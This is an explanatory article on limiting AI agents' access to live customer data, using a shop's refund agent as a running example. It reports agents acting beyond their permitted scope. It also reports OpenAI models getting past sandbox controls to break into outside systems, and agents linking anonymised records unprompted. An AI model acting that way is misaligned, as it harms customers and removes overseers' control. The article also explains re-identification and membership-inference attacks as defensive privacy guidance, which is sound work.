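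Supporters of a ban can also point out that nobody really knows how an agent will behave with live data. The agencies warn that models may act differently during evaluation, that small changes in wording can affect the results of existing evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions. Naresh Raheja, a risk-management specialist and former official at a US bank regulator, says in Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* that agents can behave in ways after deployment that nobody identified during testing.

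Uncertainty about how an agent will behave with live records is a good reason to start with a ban, but not to keep it indefinitely. An agent that never works with live records produces no evidence of how it behaves with them, so the company could never lift a ban based on uncertainty alone, however well the agent did on copies.

The legal argument has similar limits. A company that gives its agent no personal data has less to document and less to explain to a regulator, which matters to a small business without a privacy lawyer. But the GDPR's data minimisation principle allows the use of data that a legitimate task needs, so a company can't simply cite the GDPR to justify denying a refund agent access to the disputed order.

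### The case against a ban

A ban makes many agents much less useful. If a support worker spends 90 seconds looking up each order and the shop handles 300 refund claims a day, the lookups take seven and a half hours, or roughly one full-time job. Productivity is also the main reason companies build agents, as 80% of practitioners with deployed agents told Pan and colleagues. Some of the people the ICO consulted objected that too little access to data, systems and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. The ICO replied that companies will have to develop ways of managing access to personal information. That seems right, because the agent saves time by looking up orders, and it needs to see only one customer's order each time.

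Keeping good copies also costs money. Each time developers add a field to the live database, someone must decide how to sanitise it. A copy that nobody refreshes soon contains discontinued products and old prices. Companies that need a test set with correct answers must spend more. Pan and colleagues report that teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data because no public data existed. However, a company that develops its own software needs test copies anyway, so only part of this cost is due to the agent.

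Staff may also get round a ban. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that 68% see at least some unsanctioned use of AI in their organisations. Okta argues that blocking such tools leads staff to hide their use even more. This is plausible for a support worker who has 40 tickets waiting and a chatbot on her phone. If she pastes a ticket into it, the company has no contract with the supplier and no log of what she sent.

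The survey doesn't show that bans cause hidden use, however. Okta, which sells identity software for agents, didn't report whether companies with bans had more hidden use than companies without them. Extensive unsanctioned use was most common in companies that had no formal identity controls for agents yet, at 25% against 13% overall. That could just as well be because people use whatever they like where there are no rules. Either way, a company can reduce the temptation to use unapproved agents by offering an approved one that does part of the job.

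The last objection is that a ban can make a company feel safer than it is. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found a token for production, and a "test" database may be full of real orders. These risks are a reason to enforce the ban properly, because a company that can't keep live credentials away from a banned agent is unlikely to manage the finer limits that live access requires.

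A ban makes sense while developers are building and testing an agent, and permanently for data stores that its task never requires, such as backups. When the agent serves real customers, read-only access to one customer's records avoids most of the same harm and lets the agent do its job. This is the better choice if the database enforces the limit, but the shop should keep the ban if the limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

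### How much access companies give

Relatively few companies seem to keep their agents away from sensitive data. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data, but fewer than 30 people answered that question, so the figure represents about 20 systems. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about half to just over four fifths, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and concentrated on agents that had reached real users, so companies that had refused access and dropped the project are probably missing.

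The teams in the study tend to limit the agent's freedom instead. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half of the systems serve the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm. Interviewees said they put correct output ahead of security and relied largely on measures such as read-only access to keep systems secure. One team working with medical records has a contract that forbids the model's supplier to train on them, but the supplier still receives the records.

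Baron (2026) reports on another survey, of 228 IT and security professionals, which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, ran in January 2026. Only 15% said agents are not used in their production environments. The share of companies with a ban is probably even lower, because 18% of respondents said they used no agents at all.

The same survey asked how companies usually determine an agent's access:

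| How the company sets the agent's access | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Predefined rules or automation logic | 25% |
| The permissions of the person making the request | 23% |
| The agent's own permissions | 18% |
| A shared or generic account | 11% |
| No explicit limits | 4% |
| Unsure | 16% |

Mirrored rights are more common than permissions designed for the agent, although the one team in Pan's interviews that tried mirroring found it hard to get right. Of the respondents, 57% were at least moderately confident that their agents had clear identities and suitably limited access, yet 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% held both views. The second statement was about agents in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of other companies' agents when they agreed with it.

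A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for Cequence, a security company, found an even wider gap. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports that 94% of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The others relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying least privilege.

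Some of those leaders may sincerely regard broad permissions with a yearly review as appropriate, but that confidence is hard to defend when 65% of the organisations also reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. TechFinitive describes 29% of these cases as causing measurable harm and a further 36% as near misses. Because the two figures add up to exactly 65, they look more like shares of all the organisations surveyed. If so, nearly three in ten organisations had suffered harm, not the roughly two in ten that TechFinitive's description implies.

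The Cloud Security Alliance survey that asked about HIPAA drew 445 responses in September and November 2025. Of the respondents, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and only 8% said this never happened. The chief executive of Zenity, the security company that commissioned the survey, said violations were routine at nine in ten organisations. He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who may not have known.

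Each of these surveys has a sponsor that sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Aembit, which manages access for agents, paid for the January survey and helped write its questions, and Zenity did the same for the earlier one. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The gap between confidence and practice is more believable, because it appears in two surveys with different sponsors and is based on what respondents admitted about their own companies.

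In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber-security test got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had responded by setting up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

According to Reuters' unnamed sources, some banks now restrict which systems and credentials their internal agents can use. They also limit how long an agent can run, keep passwords and activity records out of its reach, and separate test environments more firmly from daily operations. Some of these controls existed before July, and the banks have tested or extended them.

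The banks haven't stopped using agents, however. Reuters says that all major US banks deploy them, including in payments and wealth management, and that no bank has yet suffered an incident of this kind. One source said that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged adoption of the newest models. Reuters doesn't say how many banks changed their rules or which customer records their agents can still read. Its report does show heavily regulated companies responding to a serious incident by narrowing agents' access rather than withdrawing it.

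### A starting policy for the shop

The shop could reasonably begin with these choices:

| Store or action | While developers build the agent | When it starts on real claims |
|---|---|---|
| Product catalogue | Live, read-only | Live, read-only |
| Orders | Sanitised copy | Live, read-only, this customer's orders |
| Customer records | Sanitised copy | Live, read-only, this customer's record without her street address |
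| Tickets | Invented tickets | Live, read-only, this customer's tickets |
| Refunds | Simulated payments | A support worker pays them |
| Backups | No access | No access |

The agent acts for the customer, so it has her access rights rather than the support worker's. The shop gives up midnight refunds for now, but the support worker no longer has to look up orders, which was most of the job.

Tickets are the hardest store to prepare for testing. Because they are free text, the shop can't replace sensitive details column by column as it can in the orders table, so invented tickets are safer. But developers tend to write them more neatly than customers do. An agent may do well on invented complaints and then fail on a real one that covers two orders, quotes a neighbour and never gives an order number.

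## Making a sanitised dataset and testing it

The shop's starting policy gives developers sanitised copies of its order and customer records, which somebody has to make. Many teams skip this step. In *AI strategy blind spot*, Singh and Bidasaria describe developers who copy production data into a test system because that is the fastest way to get realistic records. The production data can then stay there for years.

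Sathiesh Veera, who designs AI systems at AT&T, told Software Engineering Radio in 2026 that companies should keep agents away from the original sources. He would build a separate data source for each business use and filter out sensitive details as the data goes in. The shop can do this filtering in several ways. This is what one invented customer's order might look like after each:

| Version | Customer | Postcode | Born | Purchase |
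|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live record | Priya Shah | LS7 | 1993 | Kettle, £42 |
| Masked | XXXX | XXXX | XXXX | Kettle, £42 |
| Tokenised | C-4821 | P-07 | 1993 | Kettle, £42 |
| Generalised | Deleted | LS | 1990s | Kitchen appliance, £25–50 |
| Synthetic | Invented name | LS8 | 1991 | Toaster, £38 |
| Differentially private | No individual record | | | "About 310 kettles returned this year" |

### Masking and tokens

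Deletion removes a column. Veera suggests doing this with a view, a saved query that shows a table without certain columns. Masking keeps the column but overwrites its contents. Both methods protect the field well, but they also remove data the agent needs for practice. If every name and postcode reads XXXX, the refund agent can't learn to find a customer by name and postcode, and it can't tell whether two orders belong to the same person.

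Consistent tokenisation solves the second problem. Software replaces each value with a token and uses the same token wherever that value appears. For example, Priya Shah becomes C-4821 in the orders, the customer records and the tickets, so the agent can still join the three tables.

Veera mentions hashing as one way to make such tokens. A hash is a fixed calculation that turns a value into a string of characters. Nobody can reverse it, but anyone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A British mobile number is 07 followed by nine digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all billion possibilities in minutes. The shop therefore needs either to include a secret key in the calculation, or to use random tokens and store the lookup table where the agent can't reach it.

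Even perfect tokens have a weakness, because they let anyone with the dataset join a customer's records, just as the agent does. If a colleague knows that Priya bought a red kettle on 3 March and finds that order, he has her token and can use it to find all her other orders and tickets. Using different tokens in each copy at least stops people from joining the refund agent's copy to the marketing team's.

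A few known facts are enough to find someone this way. Researchers showed in 2008 that a handful of film ratings could identify a person in data that Netflix had released without names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with agents, giving them the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous users and two ratings by one of those users, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and the stars sometimes off by one. An agent running GPT-5 found the right history 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the original hand-built method. With eight known ratings, all of them found the right history at least 97% of the time.

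Like a rating history, an order history lists items and dates. The shop has 200,000 customers rather than 1,000, so two purchases would narrow the search less, but six or eight might well be enough to identify someone.

### Generalising until nobody is unique

Generalisation makes values vaguer so that people blend into groups. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers, such as postcode, birth year and sex, belongs to at least k people. Suppose the shop has removed the names from this table of late returns:

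| Row | Postcode | Born | Sex | Reason for late return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LS6 | 1984 | F | Hospital stay |
| 2 | LS6 | 1984 | F | Wrong colour |
| 3 | LS7 | 1981 | F | Faulty |
| 4 | LS6 | 1987 | M | Faulty |
| 5 | LS7 | 1989 | M | Moving house |
| 6 | LS8 | 1986 | M | Faulty |
| 7 | LS6 | 1991 | F | Hospital stay |
| 8 | LS7 | 1993 | F | Hospital stay |
| 9 | LS8 | 1998 | F | Hospital stay |

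Rows 1 and 2 share a postcode, birth year and sex. The other seven people are unique, so anyone who knows those three facts about one of them can find the right row. Shortening every postcode to LS doesn't help, because the same seven are still unique by birth year and sex. If the shop also replaces birth years with decades, the table falls into three groups:

| Postcode | Born | Sex | Rows | Reasons in the group |
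|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS | 1980s | F | 1, 2, 3 | Hospital stay, wrong colour, faulty |
| LS | 1980s | M | 4, 5, 6 | Faulty, moving house, faulty |
| LS | 1990s | F | 7, 8, 9 | Hospital stay, hospital stay, hospital stay |

Now k is 3. But a neighbour who knows that Priya is in the table, lives in Leeds and was born in 1993 still learns that she was in hospital. He can't tell which of the three rows is hers, but all three give the same reason.

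The usual remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different sensitive values. Merging the two groups of women gives six people, four of whom were in hospital, so the neighbour can be only about 67% sure, which is still a lot to learn from a table without names.

Companies also have to choose k. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench* that the British standard for health data uses 5, which gives an attacker at most a one-in-five chance of picking the right record in a group. Each extra column splits the groups further, making even 5 harder to reach. Generalisation suits a narrow table like the one above, but long order histories are almost all unique, and generalising them until five customers match would leave little more than entries like "bought something for the kitchen in spring". The refund agent would also struggle to work out a refund from a price of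 "£25–50".

### Synthetic records and differential privacy

Synthetic data consists of invented records. Developers can write them by hand or with simple rules, which exposes no real customers. They can also train a generator, a program that learns the patterns in the real records and produces new ones. A generator captures typical combinations of values that developers wouldn't think of, but it tends to lose rare cases and can leak information from the real records.

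Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood Watch*, studied three generators that hospitals and medical researchers use to share supposedly anonymous data. Each one mixes real records that resemble each other. The simplest, SMOTE, takes a real record x and a similar one y and places the new record s somewhere between them:

s = x + λ(y − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

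For example, if one customer placed two orders worth £40 and a similar customer placed six worth £120, a λ of 0.5 gives a synthetic customer with four orders worth £80. But every synthetic record lies on a straight line between two real ones. Three synthetic records on the same line are enough to reveal it, and where two of these lines cross, there is probably a real customer. An earlier attack on SMOTE used this method to recover an average of 85% of the real records in eight datasets, with no false ones, though the generator had used each real record several times.

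Lautraite and colleagues extended the attack to generators that use each record only once. It also worked on Avatar, a commercial product, at a setting that two studies of multiple sclerosis patients had used to release data. The attacker saw only the synthetic records but knew the method and its settings. They reconstructed a significant part of one original dataset, on breast tumours. This is more worrying than another of their attacks, which links synthetic records to their sources but assumes that the attacker already has all the original data. They accept that this assumption is hardly realistic.

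Differential privacy avoids judging the output by its looks and instead limits what the procedure can reveal. As Lahjouji and Colaco explain it, the results should barely change if someone adds or removes one record. Formally, a random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

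Epsilon (ε) sets how much one person's presence can shift the odds of any result. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Priya is or isn't in the data:

| ε | Most that her record can multiply the odds | Most certain the attacker can become that she is in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

A company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its epsilon has therefore said very little.

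The shop could add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to the number of customers who returned a kettle before publishing it. At an ε of 0.1, the count would usually be off by around 10, which hardly matters if the true figure is 310. But privacy losses add up, and ten such answers use a total ε of 1. An agent can ask ten questions in seconds, so the shop has to set a total privacy budget and refuse further questions once the agent has used it up. If one customer can have several records, the privacy guarantee also needs to cover all of them together.

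Differential privacy works for an agent that reports on return rates but not for one that has to look up Priya's order, because the noise needed to hide her would make the order useless. A company can also train a generator with differential privacy, which gives its synthetic records a privacy guarantee but makes them somewhat less accurate. Adding noise doesn't by itself make a generator differentially private. The inventors of Simulant, the third generator in the study, claimed that its noise did so, but Lautraite and colleagues dispute this.

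### Names and numbers in free text

Software has to find the identifiers in a ticket before it can remove them. Suppose the shop has 100,000 tickets with two identifiers in each, and its detector catches 98% of the identifiers. It would miss 4,000 of the 200,000. If the misses are random, about one ticket in 25 still contains at least one identifier.

The simplest detectors look for fixed patterns, such as an @ sign or a run of digits. They are fast but can't recognise a name they haven't been given. Others use a model trained to spot names in a sentence. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. Patterns alone caught 88.9% and missed every referee's name. Three designs that added a name-spotting model caught every detail, and the fastest added about 13 milliseconds to a nine-second request.

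Speed is no reason to skip the model, but the perfect score is weak evidence of performance on real tickets, because all the CVs followed one layout and the generator picked the referees from only five names. Even with these CVs, the researchers had to stop the software from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person.

They also replaced people's names with numbered placeholders, so that a model can tell the customer from the neighbour who takes in her parcels. This works less well when people shorten names, because the scheme gives "Andre Kowalczyk" and "Andre" different placeholders. An agent could then think that two customers were complaining.

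Krčo and colleagues ran a much harder test. They generated medical conversations, meeting transcripts and chatbot sessions, each with one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as an occupation or date of birth. They cleaned the texts with 12 tools, then used GPT-4.1 to try to recover the remaining identifiers. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if the indirect ones it recovered gave a more than one-in-five chance of picking that person out of the US population.

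| Tool | Identifiers in standard form | Identifiers in unusual form | Indirect identifiers only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio (Microsoft's open-source tool) | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

With a few added rules, Presidio caught everything in the CV study. Azure did best here, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. The researchers deliberately chose people whose details made them almost unique, so an average customer would be harder to find than these figures suggest. In a smaller test with identifiers in standard form, the rate for Presidio varied by language, from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish.

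The study also explains that a detector's catch rate can mislead because it counts every identifier equally, even though a date of birth narrows the search far more than a person's sex does. A tool could score well by removing the sex and home state from every text while leaving in the dates of birth that identify people.

### An agent that can search and join

Agents can cheaply identify people from the clues left after names are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, leaving out names and links, and had an agent search the web for each user. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. But these users had all linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile, so they weren't trying to hide, and the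 researchers say most anonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested how well masking protects against such an agent. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew the right answers. The five best model set-ups each identified the person in about 48% of them. Wen and Li then used Presidio to mask the names in 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved. The average success rate fell only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of these interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned alongside a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34%, but made the text untrue.

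That 85% applies to people who had described themselves online and whom an agent had already found once. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and they could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, since nobody could check the rest. People who describe something specific are easier to identify. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li had identified 6 of 24 scientists who mentioned particular research projects in the same set of interviews, and Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33.

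Most of the shop's customers are probably closer to the 3.4%, because there is little information on the web about who owns a cracked kettle. But a customer who mentions that she runs the only guesthouse in her village is easy to find. Turning off web search would only partly help, since three of the models in *AgentDoxx* identified between 15% and 28% of people from memory.

For the shop, the bigger danger may be inside the company, where an agent can join a table without names to one with names. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten people each, with one person in both, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. They didn't ask the agents to identify anyone, but Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. There were only 60 cases per model, but the differences are too large to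 be chance.

An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7%, 5% and zero, and the agents' scores for completing the task fell by 5 to 10 points out of 100. However, a name withheld from a response may still be in the agent's context window. When Wen and Li gave their agents a similar instruction, in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the agent had already found it in its search results, and a log of those searches would also contain it.

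The safety of a sanitised copy depends on the agent's other tools. A shop could reasonably give tokenised orders to an agent that can open nothing else. If the agent can also read the live delivery list, it can match the orders to deliveries by item and date, and the tokens protect very little.

### Testing the copy

The easiest test is to plant invented identifiers in the tickets before sanitising them, then check how many remain. The shop might add 500, written the way real customers write them, such as a phone number spelled out in words, a card number with odd spacing, or a neighbour's first name in lower case. If 30 remain, the detector misses about 6% of such identifiers, which is more useful to know than the supplier's advertised accuracy.

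Planting identifiers tests only the forms that somebody thought of, so a member of staff should also read a random sample of the sanitised tickets. If each ticket had two identifiers and the detector caught 98% of them, a sample of 1,000 tickets would contain about 40 missed identifiers, enough to show which kinds the detector overlooks.

A linkage attempt tests whether someone can identify people in the data without using any leftover names. The shop could ask 50 employees who are also customers for permission, and write down two purchases and rough dates for each. A tester then tries to find them in the sanitised copy, using an agent with the same tools as the one the shop plans to deploy. The list should also include 50 people who aren't in the copy, because a false match can do harm too. In *AgentDoxx*, when the right name was in the search results but the agent didn't choose it, the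 agent named another specific person 82% of the time. Because every correct match reveals a real customer, the shop should run the test on a system it controls.

Synthetic data needs a third test, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record helped to train the generator. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) treats a high success rate as a sign that the generator has copied its training data too closely. Revealing membership is harmful when the table covers a sensitive group, such as people who returned goods because of a hospital stay.

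Many companies use a simpler check, which measures how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one. If the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than a separate set of real records is, the data passes. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, compared this check with a proper attack, which works as follows:

1. Pick a real record to attack.
2. Train 1,000 generators on trial datasets, half of which include that record.
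3. Train a classifier to tell from the synthetic output which half each generator belongs to.
4. Try the classifier on 1,000 new generators.

The researchers scored the attack by how often it ranks a dataset made with the record above one made without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets across nine combinations of generator and data. In seven of the nine, every dataset passed the distance check, yet the attack scored above 0.8 on some unusual records. For one combination they attacked every record, and the attack scored at least 0.6 on a fifth of them. The distance check catches a generator that copies whole records but misses subtler leaks, so passing it isn't much reassurance. A company with limited time should run the attack on its most unusual customers' records first.

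A failed attack doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that a standard attack did little better than guessing against diffusion models, a newer type of generator, and so presents attacks built specifically for tables. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) tested attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets and found that none was consistently the best, so a company should try several. A small shop won't train thousands of generators to run such attacks, but it can avoid the problem by creating its test records from rules that use no real customer data.

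### Measuring what the copy costs

A copy can pass all these tests and still be useless for building an agent. Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) report in *Redakto* that redacted texts scored about as well as the originals on the simple text tasks they tried. But the refund agent also has to look up customers, match orders and calculate amounts, and a changed postcode or a rounded price can break any of these steps.

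The shop can measure the loss by having the agent handle the same claims twice, once with live records and once with the sanitised version. It might use 200 closed claims, restoring each to its state when the customer first wrote, because a later note such as "refund paid" would reveal the outcome. The model, instructions and tools should be the same in both runs. Since the live runs expose 200 real customers' records to the agent, it should have read-only access and simulated payments, and a support worker should watch and be able to stop it. Other workers then judge the recommendations without knowing which version of the records the agent used for each.

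The results might look like this:

| | Right with sanitised records | Wrong with sanitised records |
|---|---|---|
| Right with live records | 164 | 16 |
| Wrong with live records | 4 | 16 |

The agent gets 180 claims right with live records and 168 with sanitised ones, a drop of six percentage points. The results differ on 20 claims, of which the agent gets 16 right only with live records and 4 right only with sanitised ones. If sanitising made no difference, those 20 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so the shop should also repeat some of the live runs to measure how often the answers change.

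The shop can learn most from the 16 claims that only the live version got right. If nine of them failed because the agent searched by postcode and the masked field matched nobody, the shop could replace each postcode with a different real one, using the same replacement in every table. That would restore the search without revealing where anyone lives. A change like this can open a new leak, so the shop has to repeat the privacy tests afterwards. A small loss shows only that the copy is realistic enough for this task, not that an agent that behaves well on copies will also behave well on live records.

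### When the law treats data as anonymous

Under the GDPR, data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the law, if nobody can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. Pseudonymised data has had the names removed, but someone with additional information, such as the table of tokens, can restore them. For the shop, tokenised orders are still personal data because it has that table. Destroying the table may not change this, since the shop could still match the copy to its live orders by item, date and price.

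It was less clear how the law applied when a company sent such data to someone without the key, such as a model's supplier. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, addressed this in September 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case was a dispute between the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions. The SRB had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them, with codes instead of names, to a consultancy.

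The EU Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, which Chiara (2025) calls a "relative approach" in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*, this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case was about a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definitions are identical to those in the GDPR, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes.

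The shop still has its own duties, including telling customers which organisations will receive their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court judged this duty from the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time of collection. The shop would therefore have to tell its customers about the supplier even if the supplier can't identify any of them.

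The supplier's position also depends on what it can reasonably do, and a search that costs a few dollars is easier to call reasonable than one that takes an investigator a day. Krčo and colleagues note that, under British guidance, organisations should already consider language models when they assess whether a motivated intruder could identify someone. The law may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the relative approach into the GDPR, so a company should check the proposal's status before relying on the ruling.

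In the United States, HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify patient data. Under the first, Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, all dates except the year, and most geographic detail below state level. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. The hospital may keep a code for linking records back to patients, but under Safe Harbor it can't derive the code from the patient's details, so it can use a random token but not a hash of the medical record number. Under the second, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account what else the recipient could reasonably obtain.

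Safe Harbor is easier to apply to columns than to doctors' notes, which can contain identifying phrases, such as "the village's only vet", that aren't on its list of identifiers. It also gives hospitals a reason not to test their data, because a hospital that runs a linkage attempt and finds its own patients then has actual knowledge, which it might otherwise lack, that someone can identify them. The expert route is the better choice for any data that an agent with search tools will read, because the expert has to take those tools into account.

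## Granting access to live records for a task

Suppose Priya Shah's kettle arrives cracked and she asks for a refund. Even with a good sanitised copy, the agent has to read her real order to settle the claim. The shop can give the agent permanent access to the orders table or a temporary grant that covers only this claim. The temporary grant is safer but requires the shop to make more decisions, starting with which account the agent uses to log in.

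### Whose authority the agent uses

Many companies let agents use existing accounts. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity, while 52% use workload identities, which belong to a piece of software. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some companies must use more than one of these methods.

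When an agent queries a database through one account shared by all its users, people can use it to get records they aren't allowed to see. This is known as the confused deputy problem. For example, a warehouse temp who can't open tickets himself can ask the agent what a particular person has complained about, and the database will allow the query because it checks only the agent's permissions.

People can gain access to records they shouldn't see even when nobody has been careless. Greg Laws, an engineering leader at Cisco, gives an example in an article for the software company PromptQL. A sales system shows each seller only the accounts in their own territory. The company copies the table into a data warehouse, and someone gives a service account broad read access so that an automatic transfer can run. Later, a reporting tool connects with the same account, and anyone with a link to the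 report can see every territory's accounts. The territory rule exists only in the sales system, so it doesn't apply to the copy.

Laws proposes giving the agent the same access rights as its user, which would stop the warehouse temp. But employees usually have far more access than they use, and the agent would get all of it.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives the largest measurement of this gap. Oso, which sells authorisation software, and the data-security company Cyera analysed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions and opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach. Thirty-one per cent of the workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

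The headline figure of 96% unused permissions overstates the gap for a typical agent because it includes people who never open the application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those who did left 83% of their permissions unused, which is a better estimate for a support worker who has the order system open all day. A permission also counts as used whether the worker opened one document or a thousand.

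Cyera and Oso both sell products that address the problem, and they took their data from organisations that already invest in managing access. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that 13% of workers can reach regulated data and 31% can modify or delete it. These figures can't both be right, since anyone who can modify data can reach it. Oso instead applies the 31% to "sensitive" data, presumably a broader category.

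Workers may need access that they don't end up using. A support worker who answers 40 customers a day deals with about 2,400 in three months, or just over 1% of the shop's 200,000. She still needs to be able to open any customer's record, because she can't know who will write tomorrow. The agent starts work after the customer has written, so it doesn't need access to every record, and her access rights may be far too broad for it.

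The best option is usually to give the agent its own identity and work out its access for each task:

effective access = agent's own permissions ∩ user's rights ∩ what the purpose requires

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". The agent's own permissions are the most it may read on any claim. When Priya contacts the shop herself, the calculation looks like this:

| Data | Agent's own permissions | Priya's rights | Refund purpose | Result |
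|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her kettle order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her order for garden chairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Another customer's kettle order | Yes | No | No | No |
| Her street address | No | Yes | No | No |
| Staff notes on her tickets | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last row has a drawback, because the agent could miss a staff note recording that the customer has already had two refunds for the same kettle. The support worker who approves the refund therefore has to read the notes herself. If that worker, rather than Priya, had called up the agent, her rights would replace Priya's in the calculation and the agent could read the notes, but still only for this claim.

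Limiting an agent to the intersection of several sets of permissions takes more upkeep than mirroring one person's rights, and one team failed even at mirroring because its tools and documents had conflicting permissions. But the intersection gives the shop a simple rule for conflicts, which is to refuse access if any set of permissions denies it.

### From the whole database to a single answer

The shop also has to decide how finely to divide the data. For Priya's claim, the options run from coarse to fine:

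| Level of control | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Database | Everything in it, including payments and staff records |
| Table | Every customer's orders |
| Row | Priya's orders |
| Field | The item, price and delivery date of Priya's orders |
| Purpose-built interface | "Refundable, up to £42" |

Most modern databases can enforce a row rule. When Priya logs in, the shop's system opens a session with her customer number, and the database adds a condition to every query in that session that limits it to rows with that number. The agent must not be able to choose the number, because a model that makes a mistake or is manipulated could enter another customer's number when it calls the tool.

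Finding Priya's record is harder to restrict, because the τ-bench tool that finds customers by name and postcode searches the whole table. An agent that can use it freely can look up anyone. The shop could instead have an ordinary program check her name, postcode and order number, then open a session for that one customer or report that nothing matched. The same program should handle ambiguous names. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends applying the access rules before showing anyone a list of possible matches, because the list can reveal who the other customers are.

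A list of the fields an agent may read is safer than a list of the fields it may not. If developers later add a "date of birth" column, an agent barred only from street addresses will be able to read it, while an agent limited to permitted fields won't until someone decides to add it to the list.

A purpose-built interface restricts access the most. A program reads the delivery date, the price and the returns policy, then gives the agent only the result: whether the order qualifies for a refund and for how much. The agent never sees the underlying record. However, developers have to write such a program for each kind of question, and customers will ask questions nobody foresaw, such as whether they can return a kettle they received as a wedding present.

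Even narrow answers can reveal more than intended. If an agent can ask whether an order arrived before any given date, it can work out the exact date in a few questions. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a similar leak in a calendar. An agent that can read only this week's entries may find one marked "weekly" and so learn about next week too.

These rules also need to apply wherever the data is stored. If the live database limits the agent to Priya's rows but the warehouse copy doesn't, the agent may get its answer from the warehouse. Laws recommends writing each rule once, outside any single application, and having every system consult it.

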